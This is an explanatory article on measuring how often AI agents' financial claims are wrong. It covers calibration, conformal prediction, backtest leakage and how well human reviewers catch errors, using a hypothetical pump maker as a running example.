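### From doctors to language models

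The statisticians Dawid and Skene published one of these methods in 1979, for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the correct diagnoses. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority view, and uses them to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Unlike the three-checker formula, it allows for checkers that are better at recognizing true claims than false ones.

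The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) avoid this in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* with a more general version of the three-checker calculation, which uses the correlations between the checkers' verdicts. Their method also estimates recall and the false-positive rate separately. It still assumes that errors are independent and that most checkers are better than chance.

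Logical rules can supply extra information. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined agreement between classifiers with logical rules, such as that nothing is both a city and an animal. A program that assigns both labels to the same thing has made an error. Their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on four datasets. The pump maker could use similar rules in bookkeeping, where the same dollar cannot be both a loan repayment and a repair expense.

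All these methods have difficulty with language models because the models' errors overlap so much. Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate a ceiling on false agreement between models. On film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs exceeded that ceiling because the method had counted shared mistakes as correct answers. Kohli used the same method to combine the nine judges' votes, and it lowered their accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset but raised it by 0.8 points on another. *AGORA* (2026) describes a newer method that matched human ratings better than other standard ways of combining judges, but it also inherits any bias that all the judges share.

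In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two checkers can be enough if they examine two groups of items with different error rates. Evans (2022) explains in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* how to apply this idea from medical testing to computer programs. For example, the pump maker could run two checkers on a batch of invoices from a careful supplier and a batch from a careless one. Each batch produces four counts: invoices flagged by both checkers, only by A, only by B, or by neither. The four counts add up to the batch size, so only three are independent, and two batches provide six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: each checker's recall and false-positive rate, and the share of bad invoices in each batch.

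The calculation works only if each checker performs equally well on both batches. If the careless supplier's mistakes are obvious and the careful supplier's are subtle, recall will differ between the batches and the results will be wrong. The checkers' errors must also be independent within each batch, so Evans recommends checkers that work on different principles and do not fail for the same reasons.

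The pump maker could, for example, pair a language model with a program that follows fixed rules. The two would probably share fewer errors than two language models would, but they could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same documents.

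## Does a model's stated confidence predict whether it is right?

The pump maker's agent could attach a confidence level to every claim in its monthly report. If those levels were reliable, the accountant could concentrate on the doubtful claims and roughly estimate the error rate of the rest. In most tests, a language model's stated confidence gives some indication of which answers are right, but it is usually too high.

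### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the agent estimates the chance that each of 100 customers will pay on time, and the company later records who did:

| Stated chance | Customers | Paid on time | Share who paid on time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
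| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each row:

0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, or 0.12.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the agent gives a customer an 80% chance of paying on time, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the customer does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the customer pays late. Lower scores are better. The agent's score is 0.246, slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

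Forecasting the average chance of 63% for all 100 customers would give an ECE of zero and a better Brier score, 0.233, but would not show which customers were more likely to pay on time. The agent's forecasts did show this, since customers with higher forecasts paid on time more often. If the company replaced the agent's figures with the observed rates of 55%, 65% and 75%, the Brier score would fall to 0.228. The agent's forecasts therefore contained useful information, but their overconfidence worsened the Brier score by more than that information improved it.

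In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of overconfidence in mathematics. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then try to solve them. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, it gave itself an average chance of 61.7% but solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

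The model's forecasts were much better at ranking the problems than at estimating its chance of solving them. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 7% of the others. Selection may explain some of the overconfidence, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates highly will tend to keep those it has overrated. A company that asks an agent to list its most certain findings could get overrated ones for the same reason.

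### Asking the model or reading its probabilities

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the answer is only more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

Models that state the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was right as often as GPT but stated an average confidence of only 89%. A company would need each model's track record to interpret its stated confidence.

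A second method uses the probabilities a language model calculates for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A developer can ask the model whether a claim is true and read the probability of the token "True". This measures how likely the model is to write that word, which may differ from how likely the claim is to be true.

*Depth or Description?* (2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on four models, using standard datasets in which the true frequencies are known. When the models had to state a percentage, they answered exactly 0 or 100 in 77% to 97% of cases. Token probabilities produced fewer confident errors, although Gemma's were nearly as extreme, with 94.7% below 1% or above 99%. The ECE was almost the same for both methods, at 0.089 for stated percentages and 0.095 for token probabilities. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide a difference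 in how often models make confident errors, so a company that worries about these errors should count them separately.

### Asking the same question many times

The third method is to ask a question repeatedly and treat the share of matching answers as the confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often a model repeats the same mistake. The study used 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by asking each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and others came from a mathematics competition.

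Strong agreement among GPT-4.1's answers to the same question was hardly any evidence that the majority answer was right. At least 80% of its answers matched on 77% of the science results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%), compared with 52% overall. Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When that model reasoned step by step, its error rate was 42% overall and 28% on the questions with strong agreement.

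GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones that reason before answering may behave differently. Ding also ran a small check on 48 science questions with Claude Opus 4.7, a later model that has also since been replaced. Its answers were highly consistent on 88% of the questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 42% of all the questions. A few questions seem to have faulty answer keys, which would make these error rates somewhat too high.

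Some of the agreement also came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of the questions, so the model must often have been choosing an option for its position in the list. This bias would not affect an agent that writes a revenue figure, because it has no list of options to choose from.

None of the three methods is clearly the best predictor of correctness. On 50 science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for repeated sampling, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for token probabilities, but the sample was too small to rank them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) stresses that stated confidence and token probabilities are different measurements, so a cutoff that works for one, such as accepting answers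 above 90%, may be wrong for the other.

### Ranges that are too narrow

For a number such as next quarter's revenue, a model usually expresses its confidence as a range. That confidence can be tested by measuring coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage on FermiEval, a set of rough-estimate questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges meant to contain the answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time.

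The models in that average were small, cheap ones that are now obsolete, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their ranges also barely changed with the confidence level requested. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if it had access to only some of the possible values, and so leaves out the extremes. Ranges built from token probabilities did better, with coverage of 85%, 89% and 90%, but only GPT-4o mini's provider supplied enough of those probabilities to test this method.

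Larger models also give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on forecasting 1,000 numbers in the news, about a quarter of them in business, finance and technology. The models could search about 320,000 articles before giving a range meant to contain the true number 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained it most often, 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, 61.5% of the time. Newer generations of a model generally did better than older ones, so the models of late 2026 may come closer to 90%.

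When the request did not name a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, so a company should always ask for a specific level. Coverage was also worse for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The pump maker's revenue could be written as 4.2 million or 4,200,000, so the choice of unit changes the size of the number the model gives. Qin and Andriushchenko did not test whether changing the unit improves coverage, but a company could easily try it.

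A model can achieve perfect coverage by giving uselessly wide ranges, such as zero to a trillion dollars for revenue. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, therefore penalizes both width and misses, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the range. If revenue is $3.9 million, the range of $4.0 to 4.6 million scores 0.6 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.6, while a range of $3.7 to 4.9 million scores 1.2. If revenue is $4.3 million, both ranges contain it and the narrower one scores better, at 0.6 against 1.2.

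### A flawed test of yes-or-no forecasts

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Five models, all since replaced, forecast 300 events that resolved in October and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, while the other four ranged from 0.28 to 0.40, with GPT-5.2 the worst. Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration.

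That conclusion probably rests on GPT-5.2 reporting a different probability from the one the test scored. The instructions were to give the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, since it answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions but gave a probability below 50% only once. The scoring therefore treated a correct "no" with 95% confidence as a large error. Three of the other models seem to have done the same thing some of the time.

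Two other results from the test do not depend on that reading. GPT-5.2 stated an average confidence of 80% and was right 65% of the time, a gap of 15 points instead of 40. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. The models were still overconfident, but much less so than the ECE suggests. A company that asks its agent for probabilities should check that they are defined the same way for the agent and the scoring program.

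Models are not always overconfident. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in forecasts of soccer matches, where the probabilities roughly matched how often each result occurred. Those probabilities were averaged across seven models, which may have hidden overconfidence in individual models. Each model's confidence also helped predict whether it was right, since the favored result occurred in 49.8% of the least confident forecasts and 73.1% of the most confident.

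### Forecasting skill in late 2026

AI forecasts have improved greatly since most of these tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI bots and professional forecasters, scored so that zero means the two teams did equally well. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points.

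The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. Several AI systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

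Some tournament questions resemble business forecasts, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the bots beat the professionals on numeric questions, of which there were only 21, and lost on the other types. Severe overconfidence would have lowered the bots' scores, so their calibration has probably improved along with their accuracy. But the scores combine calibration and accuracy, and they don't measure how often a bot's 90% ranges contain the answer.

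The best bots are also more elaborate than a typical finance agent. The spring winner's developer says the bot gathers news from several services and combines the results of multiple runs. Metaculus entered its own bots, which gave standard models news summaries and a shared prompt, and none finished in the top ten. If the pump maker's agent asks one model once for a revenue range, it resembles Metaculus's bots more than the winner.

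### Widening ranges with past errors

A company can adjust its agent's ranges with conformal prediction, which uses the errors in past forecasts to work out how much wider new ranges should be. Suppose the pump maker has 40 past revenue forecasts with 90% ranges. About 36 of those ranges should have contained the actual revenue, but only 24 did.

For each past forecast, the accountant measures how far the result was from the middle of the range and divides that distance by half the range's width. A ratio of 1 or less means the range contained the result. If the forecast was $4.0 to 4.6 million and revenue was $4.84 million, the ratio is 0.54 / 0.3 = 1.8.

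The accountant then sorts the 40 ratios from smallest to largest and takes the 37th. If it is 1.8, every new range should be 1.8 times as wide. A new forecast of $4.0 to 4.6 million has a middle of 4.3 and a half-width of 0.3, so it becomes

$4.3 million ± 1.8 × $0.3 million = $3.76 to 4.84 million.

The 37th ratio is the smallest that guarantees the 90% target. If the next forecast is like the 40 old ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 37th of the old ratios is therefore at least 37/41, or 90.2%. With the 36th, the guarantee would be only 36/41, or 87.8%. In general, for n past forecasts and a target of 90%, the rank is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

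The argument holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or its errors don't follow a bell curve. Epstein and colleagues used a version that extends both ends of every range by the same distance, which brought the FermiEval ranges close to their stated coverage. Scaling the ranges by a ratio makes more sense when the forecasts differ in size, as they would for a company with one large product and several small ones.

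The guarantee is an average. With only 40 past forecasts, the actual coverage will usually be between about 82% and 97% if the errors are independent. A 90% range requires at least nine past forecasts and a 99% range at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of forecasts.

The main assumption is that future cases resemble past ones, or more exactly that the old and new forecasts could have come in any order. This assumption would fail if the pump maker entered a new market, changed the agent's instructions or switched to a new model. Collecting 40 quarterly results would take ten years, and few companies would keep the same model for that long. Forecasting each product or region separately would produce results faster, but a single recession could make all the forecasts wrong at once, so 40 of them would provide less evidence than 40 independent ones.

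### Backtests and answers the model has already seen

A backtest avoids the wait for results by having the agent "forecast" past quarters. The test can mislead if the model has access to information from after the forecast date, a problem called leakage. For example, a model that read a company's 2025 results during training can give a narrow range around the right figure. The backtest would then show excellent coverage even if the model could not forecast 2027 well.

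In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) told a model to judge old headlines without hindsight, but points out that this instruction cannot erase what the model learned in training. The headlines included their exact dates, so the model may have remembered what markets did next.

A safer test uses only events that happened after the model's training data ends. Qin and Andriushchenko chose models with a training cutoff before September 2025, asked about outcomes from that month onward, and limited the searchable news to January through August. Nel used only questions that closed after the latest cutoff of the five models tested. This approach leaves a short test period, which was only 46 days in KalshiBench.

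A model's training data is unlikely to include a private company's sales figures, but it probably includes information about how the economy performed. If the data shows that steel prices jumped in a certain quarter, the model has an advantage it would not have had at the time. The pump maker would also have to hide its own later records from the agent, including any spreadsheet updated after the forecast date.

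### When calibration removes the signal

Adjusting a forecast to fit past results can also remove everything the model contributed. Mohanty had GPT-5.6 Luna read up to 25 headlines a day and rate their importance for American stocks from 0 to 100. Mohanty then tested whether the rating improved forecasts of the next day's risk for two stock market funds, compared with forecasts based on option prices alone. The four forecasts covered the chance of a large move and the size of price swings for each fund.

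Mohanty used 2022 data to decide how much weight each forecast should give the rating. All four weights came out as zero, so the adjusted forecasts were identical to those based on option prices. The 856 ratings of later days that Mohanty had already paid for could not affect the result.

The immediate cause was a rule that the weights could not be negative, which assumed that more important news meant more risk. Without the rule, all four weights were negative, but the forecasts still did not improve. Counting the relevant headlines, which costs almost nothing, clearly improved one of the four forecasts but made two others worse. The ratings were weakly correlated with the size of the next day's price moves (0.14 and 0.13 for the two funds). Both correlations fell to about 0.05 after accounting for option prices, which already reflected most of the same information.

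Good calibration therefore does not prove that the language model contributed anything. If the pump maker's adjusted revenue forecast performs well, last year's sales figures may be the reason. Before paying for a large test, Mohanty recommends a cheap check, which is to change the model's input to the fitted forecast and see whether the forecast changes. Comparing the result with a trivial baseline, such as last year's revenue for the same quarter, is also useful.

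### Claims that never resolve

Every method here for testing or correcting confidence requires known outcomes, so the pump maker can use them only on claims it can eventually check, such as those about revenue and late payments. It then has to judge whether the findings apply to claims that it can't check.

A calibration result is most likely to transfer when the model, its instructions, the kind of information and the kind of judgment all stay the same. Even fairly small differences can matter. In *QuantSightBench*, coverage was about 86% when a model searched the news once and 65% when it searched five times, presumably because it searched more on harder questions. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones. A company that measured calibration only on easy questions and relevant files would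 overestimate how reliable its agent is in harder conditions.

The agent's record on revenue forecasts is good evidence of how reliable its forecast of next quarter's revenue is, and weaker evidence for its forecast of a new pump's sales. It is little evidence for the agent's estimate of the warranty provision, which depends on failure rates and repair costs rather than orders. If the agent gives a 90% range of $250,000 to $370,000 for the provision, the accountant could widen it by the factor of 1.8 that worked for revenue. The wider range would be a guess, with no guarantee that it is wide enough, but it may well be better than the original because models' ranges are so often too narrow. The company has no checkable claim similar to the 1,100 saved hours, so the accountant should give almost no weight to a statement that the agent is 90% sure of that figure.

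## How well do human reviewers catch the errors?

In the most relevant experiment so far, managers found fewer than half of the errors in documents from their own field. Many companies count on human review to stop AI errors, as when the pump maker's accountant reads the monthly report before it goes to the bank.

### Managers and planted errors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers five documents with deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers got budget documents and human resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, some that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had, but the drafts were identical across the three groups.

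The comparison group were managers who thought the drafts came from an AI tool and whose companies did not list AI agents on their organization charts. They caught 42% of the errors on average, and 29% of the problems they flagged were not errors. Four minutes per document is not long, so an accountant with more time might do better.

Excessive trust in AI does not seem to explain the low recall, because managers who thought a person had written the drafts did about as well. The "AI employee" label also made no difference on average, but among managers whose companies already put AI agents on the organization chart, it lowered a combined score for recall and precision by about 7 percentage points, or 16%. The published summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect as 18% fewer errors found and doesn't mention that it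 appeared only in this subgroup.

The managers were also poor judges of their own reviews. When asking for a second reviewer was free, 98% of the comparison group asked for one. The researchers then set a reward for managers who asked after catching fewer than half of the errors, and a penalty for those who asked after catching more. Under these terms, 45% asked, and 58% of managers chose correctly given how many errors they had caught, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. An accountant's belief that a report has no errors is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

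### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) looked for it in a task similar to bookkeeping. The 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports alongside values an AI had extracted from them, and accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong value if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. If the pump maker's accountant can approve an entry with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, more wrong entries will probably get through.

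Human reviewers sometimes give up a correct answer after seeing an AI's. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in an image, saw the AI's estimate, and then gave a final answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

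The researchers divide the 38 reversals by all 560 cases and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. That understates how often experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 cases include those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. If the AI had wrongly contradicted a correct expert 100 times, the experts would have given in 38% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse, which is a concern for anyone reviewing accounts under month-end deadlines.

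Reviewers can also trust AI too little. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted good advice from specialists who used AI, and as a result were more willing to accept aggressive estimates from a company's management. An auditor would make a similar mistake by dismissing an AI tool's correct warning that the pump maker's warranty provision was too low.

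It is hard to say how much reviewers should trust an AI estimate when no true value is available. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives valued a patent after seeing an auditor's estimate. Among executives told that their own company used AI, those who thought the estimate came from an AI system moved nearly 20% closer to it than those who thought it came from a person, a difference of $1,045,391. Because the patent was fictitious, the experiment could not show whether the executives were right to follow the AI.

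### Accountants at work

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants at work by surveying 277 of them and analyzing hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize firms. The firms' software can suggest a category for each transaction and give a confidence score. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low, but junior accountants were more likely to accept these uncertain suggestions, according to Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports the researchers' concern that accountants tend to follow the AI on uncertain transactions even when it suggests diverging categories.

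Neither these two findings nor the study's main measures of quality show what share of errors reviewers catch. Accountants who used AI closed the books 7.5 days sooner each month, and their ledgers had 12% more separate accounts, but a prompt, detailed ledger can still contain errors.

A small experiment by the same researchers provides more direct evidence. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes their finding that randomly chosen participants with AI help categorized accounts faster and more accurately than those without it. So a person working with AI can do better than a person working alone, even if they miss some of the AI's errors. For the pump maker, the relevant comparison is between the errors that reviewers miss now and the errors its staff made before it bought the agent, which it may never have counted.

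### What helps a reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the finished text has little to check it against. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on financial briefs with planted errors, and limited how many lines of the companies' statements it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The test used only 25 flawed briefs at each limit and no human reviewers, so the exact percentages won't carry over to an accountant. But a person who cannot see the companies' statements is in much the same position as the AI reviewer with no lookups.

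The same test offers a way to decide when a full check is worth the time. It priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each missed error at 10 hours. Checking nine lines costs 27 minutes, so it pays when the chance that a brief contains an error is above

27 / 600 = 4.5%.

At three minutes per claim, checking all 50 claims in an investment memo would take 150 minutes. This would save time overall if more than 25% of memos contained an error that would otherwise waste ten hours. In the study by Luo and colleagues, 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Many of those errors would waste far less than ten hours, however, so a company should use its own time estimates.

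Explanations are a less dependable aid to reviewers than sources. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the ledger makes the $4.2 million revenue figure that easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about why the figure is reasonable does not.

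Recomputing figures can catch errors that reading misses. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a program recalculated numbers in AI-written drafts. It caught 11 of the 13 errors that a human checker found, while an AI agent that audited the drafts caught two. The program may have caught a smaller share of all the errors, because the human checked only a sample of the numbers that the program had passed. The program also flagged 24 correct numbers.

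The human checker also made mistakes, even when working from the raw files. Two AI audits had agreed that 13 of the numbers were wrong, but the checker accepted six of those numbers. In three cases, the checker treated written notes in a results file as evidence. The instructions did not clearly rule this out, but a second human checker did not accept the notes. The pump maker should therefore tell its reviewers what counts as evidence. Otherwise, an accountant might confirm the invoice claim from the agent's own summary.

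*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The pump maker's accountant could write down a rough warranty provision before opening the agent's report. An accountant who had arrived at $450,000 would have a reason to question the agent's $310,000 that they might otherwise lack. Deciding first doesn't remove the problem, since the pathology experts had also committed to an answer before they changed it.

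### Errors that got past review

Some of the world's largest accounting firms have published invented citations. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, found false claims and references to nonexistent works in at least four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. PwC replied that it expects all its people to follow its quality control processes. GPTZero says it has documented similar problems at Deloitte, EY and KPMG. *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026) covers the KPMG case, in which a paper promoting AI apparently contained invented material.

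In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about $290,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained made-up references. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, argues that recent failures at large firms support concerns about using AI in auditing. Those failures are at least as good evidence that people at the firms were not checking the work properly.

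Reviewers could have checked for all of these errors. A search usually shows within a minute whether a cited paper exists. A reviewer who skips that search is unlikely to notice a poor warranty provision, which takes much more work to assess. But these incidents don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many sound reports the same firms produced with AI or how many invented citations their reviewers removed in time.

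### What executives believe

Surveys suggest that errors often get past review, but they mostly record what people think has happened. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports on a survey that the software company Macabacus conducted among its own users. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The headline overstates this evidence, because 46% of that group chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed", which is a guess. Macabacus also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tools for producing financial models and presentations.

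The same survey found that 85% of respondents spend at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated material before it goes to a client. It did not measure what share of the errors they catch.

In another survey, reported in Gaetano (2026), *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. This is better evidence than suspicions of error, although nobody checked the executives' answers. The figure is a share of executives, so it doesn't measure how many reports were wrong. A company would count the same whether it sent out one wrong report or a hundred in every thousand.

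For a broader survey commissioned by IBM, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in September 2026. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, and 40% of those organizations changed their AI policies in response. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* that these are executives' reports, not an independent audit of failures. An AI-related incident also may not be an error in a financial claim.

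### Where to spend limited time

A company that cannot review every answer can start with those most likely to be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested ways to find them using about 6,100 questions on company filings. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small enough for a company to run on its own computers, got 30% to 40% of the answers wrong.

Wang's main method was a probe of the model's internal activity, like those that Gorbett and colleagues used. While it works, a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The probe takes the lists from two-thirds of the way through the layers and averages them over all the tokens in the answer. Calling the averaged list h, it then calculates

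score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The weights w and the constant b come from training on answers already marked right or wrong. A low score means that the answer resembles earlier wrong ones, so it goes to a reviewer first.

The alternative in the table is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true". Each figure is the share of all wrong answers that end up in front of a reviewer:

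| Answers reviewed | Random choice | Qwen: own verdict | Qwen: probe | Llama: own verdict | Llama: probe | Gemma: own verdict | Gemma: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 37% | 45% | 36% | 38% | 32% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 58% | 48% | 51% | 44% | 58% |

The probe was most useful for errors that a model repeats. When all eight repeat answers to a question matched the original, 15% to 23% of the answers were still wrong, depending on the model. With reviewers checking 20% of all answers, the probe sent them 40% of Qwen's repeated errors, compared with 23% for the model's own verdict.

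Even good routing leaves many errors unreviewed. Out of 1,000 answers from Qwen, about 301 would be wrong. The 200 most suspicious answers would include about 135 of those, so reviewing them would leave about 166 wrong answers among the other 800. That is an error rate of 21%, compared with 30% if the 200 were chosen at random.

These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognizes every error. If reviewers caught only 42% of the errors in front of them, like the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, they would find 57 of the 301. A reviewer checking one suspicious answer against the right filing would probably do better. But review gets duller as the AI improves. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the probe worked equally well, a reviewer would read 200 answers to find nine errors and could easily stop paying attention.

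The probe works only on a model that the pump maker runs itself. It also needs training on the task at hand. When Wang trained it on one set of financial questions and tested it on another, it usually did worse than the model's own signals. The pump maker can't train it on warranty provisions because they have no marked answers.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first limit by training a separate model to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. That training still requires answers that somebody has graded. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 on answers from models included in its training and averaged 0.81 on 13 others. Most of the test questions came from subjects such as mathematics and science, so a company would have to test it on its own accounts before relying on it.

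Whatever the company uses to choose suspicious answers, it still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

### Measuring your own reviewers

Planted errors can test the accountant as well as the agent. If the pump maker plants 20 in a draft report and the accountant finds 12, the estimated recall is 60%. Suppose the accountant also finds nine real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft contained about

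9 / 0.6 = 15 real errors,

so about six remain. Somebody also has to remove the planted errors before the report goes to the bank.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, so it is worth planting errors of varying difficulty. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an experiment on whether an AI assistant helps researchers find errors in an AI-written paper, used a language model to propose errors and rate each one as easy, medium or hard to find. All the participants reviewed the same paper with the same 36 errors. The pump maker could do the same and calculate recall separately for each level.

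A test of human reviewers should also include errors made by deleting information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and together they found 93. In the seven errors they all missed, Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may well have the same weakness, since nothing on the page looks wrong when, for example, a note about a product recall is missing.

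A second method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same report without consulting each other, and the company compares their lists. Suppose that the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that is also the second reviewer's recall on the whole report, then the 24 errors are 60% of the total:

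24 / 0.6 = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors.

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18) and missed an estimated four. Biologists use the same estimation method to work out how many fish are in a lake from two catches.

The method assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are obvious and others are hard for everyone. If the report had 20 more errors that could be found only by checking a contract neither reviewer opened, the true total would be 60, but the estimate would still be 40.

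The estimate can be far too low. In Song's experiment with AI reviewers, there were 150 errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so the formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. That implies both models missed about 17 errors, but they actually missed 65. Two accountants with the same training and checklist could easily miss the same errors too. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should help, but it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

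False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If each reviewer in the first example also flagged ten correct items, with none in common, the lists would contain 40 and 34 items and the estimate would rise to 40 × 34 / 18, or about 76. The company therefore has to confirm each finding before calculating.

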